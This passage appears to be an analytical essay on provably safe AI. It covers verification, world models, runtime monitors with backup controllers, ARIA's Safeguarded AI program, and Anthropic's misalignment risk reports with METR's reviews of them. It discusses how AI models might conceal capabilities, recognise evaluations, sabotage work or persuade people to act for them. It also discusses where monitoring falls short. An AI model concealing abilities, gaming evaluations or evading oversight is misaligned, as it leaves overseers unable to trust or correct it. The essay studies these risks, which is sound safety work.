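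The model needed for a proof about a DNA synthesizer depends on the exact claim. Proving that the machine never makes a sequence on a given list requires a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares a demand of this kind to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does.

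Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, a collision-avoidance system that makes 100 decisions in an encounter keeps 99.99 percent of its guarantee. A grid controller that makes one decision a minute for a year has a guarantee of only 59 percent. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. A one-day approval would raise the guarantee to 99.9 percent for that day, but over 365 days it would still fall to 59 percent unless each check made the model more accurate. Somebody also has to estimate ε, which no proof can do.

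A second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to take control would have to make complicated plans that work reliably, so if it can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while the guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's own model of the world may also be a neural network that no human expert can audit.

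Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal argument. Tests on a real system, however, can reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to model. Testing revealed TaxiNet's problem with its own shadow, though that testing was done in a simulator.

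In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an advocate of provable safety answered that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, only those they design to be verifiable. The center's work supports this for small systems, since changes to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS made it possible to complete proofs that had failed before. But redesign can simplify only the machine, and Dickson's objection is mostly about everything around it.

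Engineers can also plan for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two diverge. Switching off the AI is often not enough, since a moving car still needs steering. A monitor works well if errors show up gradually, as when demand on a power grid drifts from the forecast. It offers less protection against a planning system that causes no visible anomaly until it is too late for the backup to help.

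### What cheaper proofs change

The best verifiers still fail on many queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, so a proof about the whole behavior of a leading language model is far out of reach. The proposal doesn't always require such a proof. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a C program into Rust, and the verifier checks that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The verifier doesn't have to analyze the language model, because only the finished program will run.

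A related idea is to replace a network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to perform the same task. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those missing from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, but much of what a language model does may have neither.

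For years, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the expert labor that proofs required. The advocate who answered Dickson predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety. The prediction about theorem proving has come true, and AI systems now prove research-level theorems, often in a form that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. Marabou's certificates work on the same principle.

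This makes verifiers much stronger and cheaper, but it doesn't make specifications and world models easier to validate. An AI prover might find a certificate for a grid with thousands of variables, but the proof wouldn't show whether the limit of 0.1 on disturbances is right. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Careless specifications may even become more common if proofs are easy to produce, since a company could generate thousands of certificates for properties that nobody has thought about.

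AI can help with specifications too, by finding edge cases, hidden assumptions or cases where two versions conflict. But here no small, trusted program can check whether a specification matches what people want. If the AI suggesting the specification has the wrong goals, its suggestions may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ammann therefore considers it an open question how much the approach depends on the AI systems already being aligned and reliable.

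### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, with a budget of £59 million, has been the largest practical test of these ideas. Dalrymple planned to build a "gatekeeper", in which AI systems would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. He wanted at least one organization to use such a system in its operations. A convincing demonstration might then persuade rival AI developers and governments to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. He thought they could agree to this if the plan took less than 15 years and provided more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

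In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the machine-learning part of the program shortly before applications closed. Frontier models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive without special funding, and the program would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million for the machine-learning work to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, who coauthored the 2024 proposal, later succeeded Dalrymple as program director.

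The revised plan also drops the original political aim. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the program focuses on making society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Power grids and other physical systems remain a later goal, but the program is due to end in late 2027.

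Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because programs have clearer specifications than power grids or conversations. It also has a good precedent in an earlier DARPA program, where formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. However, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

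The program now uses AI mainly to prove that other things are safe, and secondarily to prove that AI itself is safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* favors the idea of verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. This seems right, because secure software would leave a misaligned AI with fewer systems to break into but wouldn't stop it from persuading people to act on its behalf. The talk also says that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built general AI.

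*Provably Safe AI* proposes to solve the competition problem with a legal ban on human-level general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds. The speaker compares this to the rule against selling drugs without such bounds. But drug companies get their figures by testing drugs in clinical trials, so the comparison is a good argument for requiring numbers but a weaker one for requiring proofs.

### How a frontier developer argues safety now

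Companies that build the most capable models don't offer guarantees of this kind. Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes reports that argue from many pieces of evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low".

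Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior and has escaped notice. The evidence for this claim includes experience with earlier models, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and an assessment of their behavior. The report also claims that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm in several of the remaining cases.

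The argument has rough counterparts to the three components of guaranteed safe AI. The specification is the absence of catastrophic harm, which the report doesn't express in formal logic. A list of ways harm could occur takes the place of the world model, and one of the eight claims is that this list is sufficient. Tests and expert judgment take the place of the verifier. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, the weakness of testing that Dalrymple and colleagues emphasized.

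METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

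In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it made no redactions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes more generally that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Under the 2024 proposal, an outsider could check the certificate without trusting the company, and would then have to judge only the specification and the world model. No one can yet write either for a general-purpose model.

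The argument that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited resembles one used in ordinary engineering, where a machine may be safe because it isn't powerful enough to cause the accident. But a machine's power stays the same after certification, while each new AI model may be more capable than the last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.
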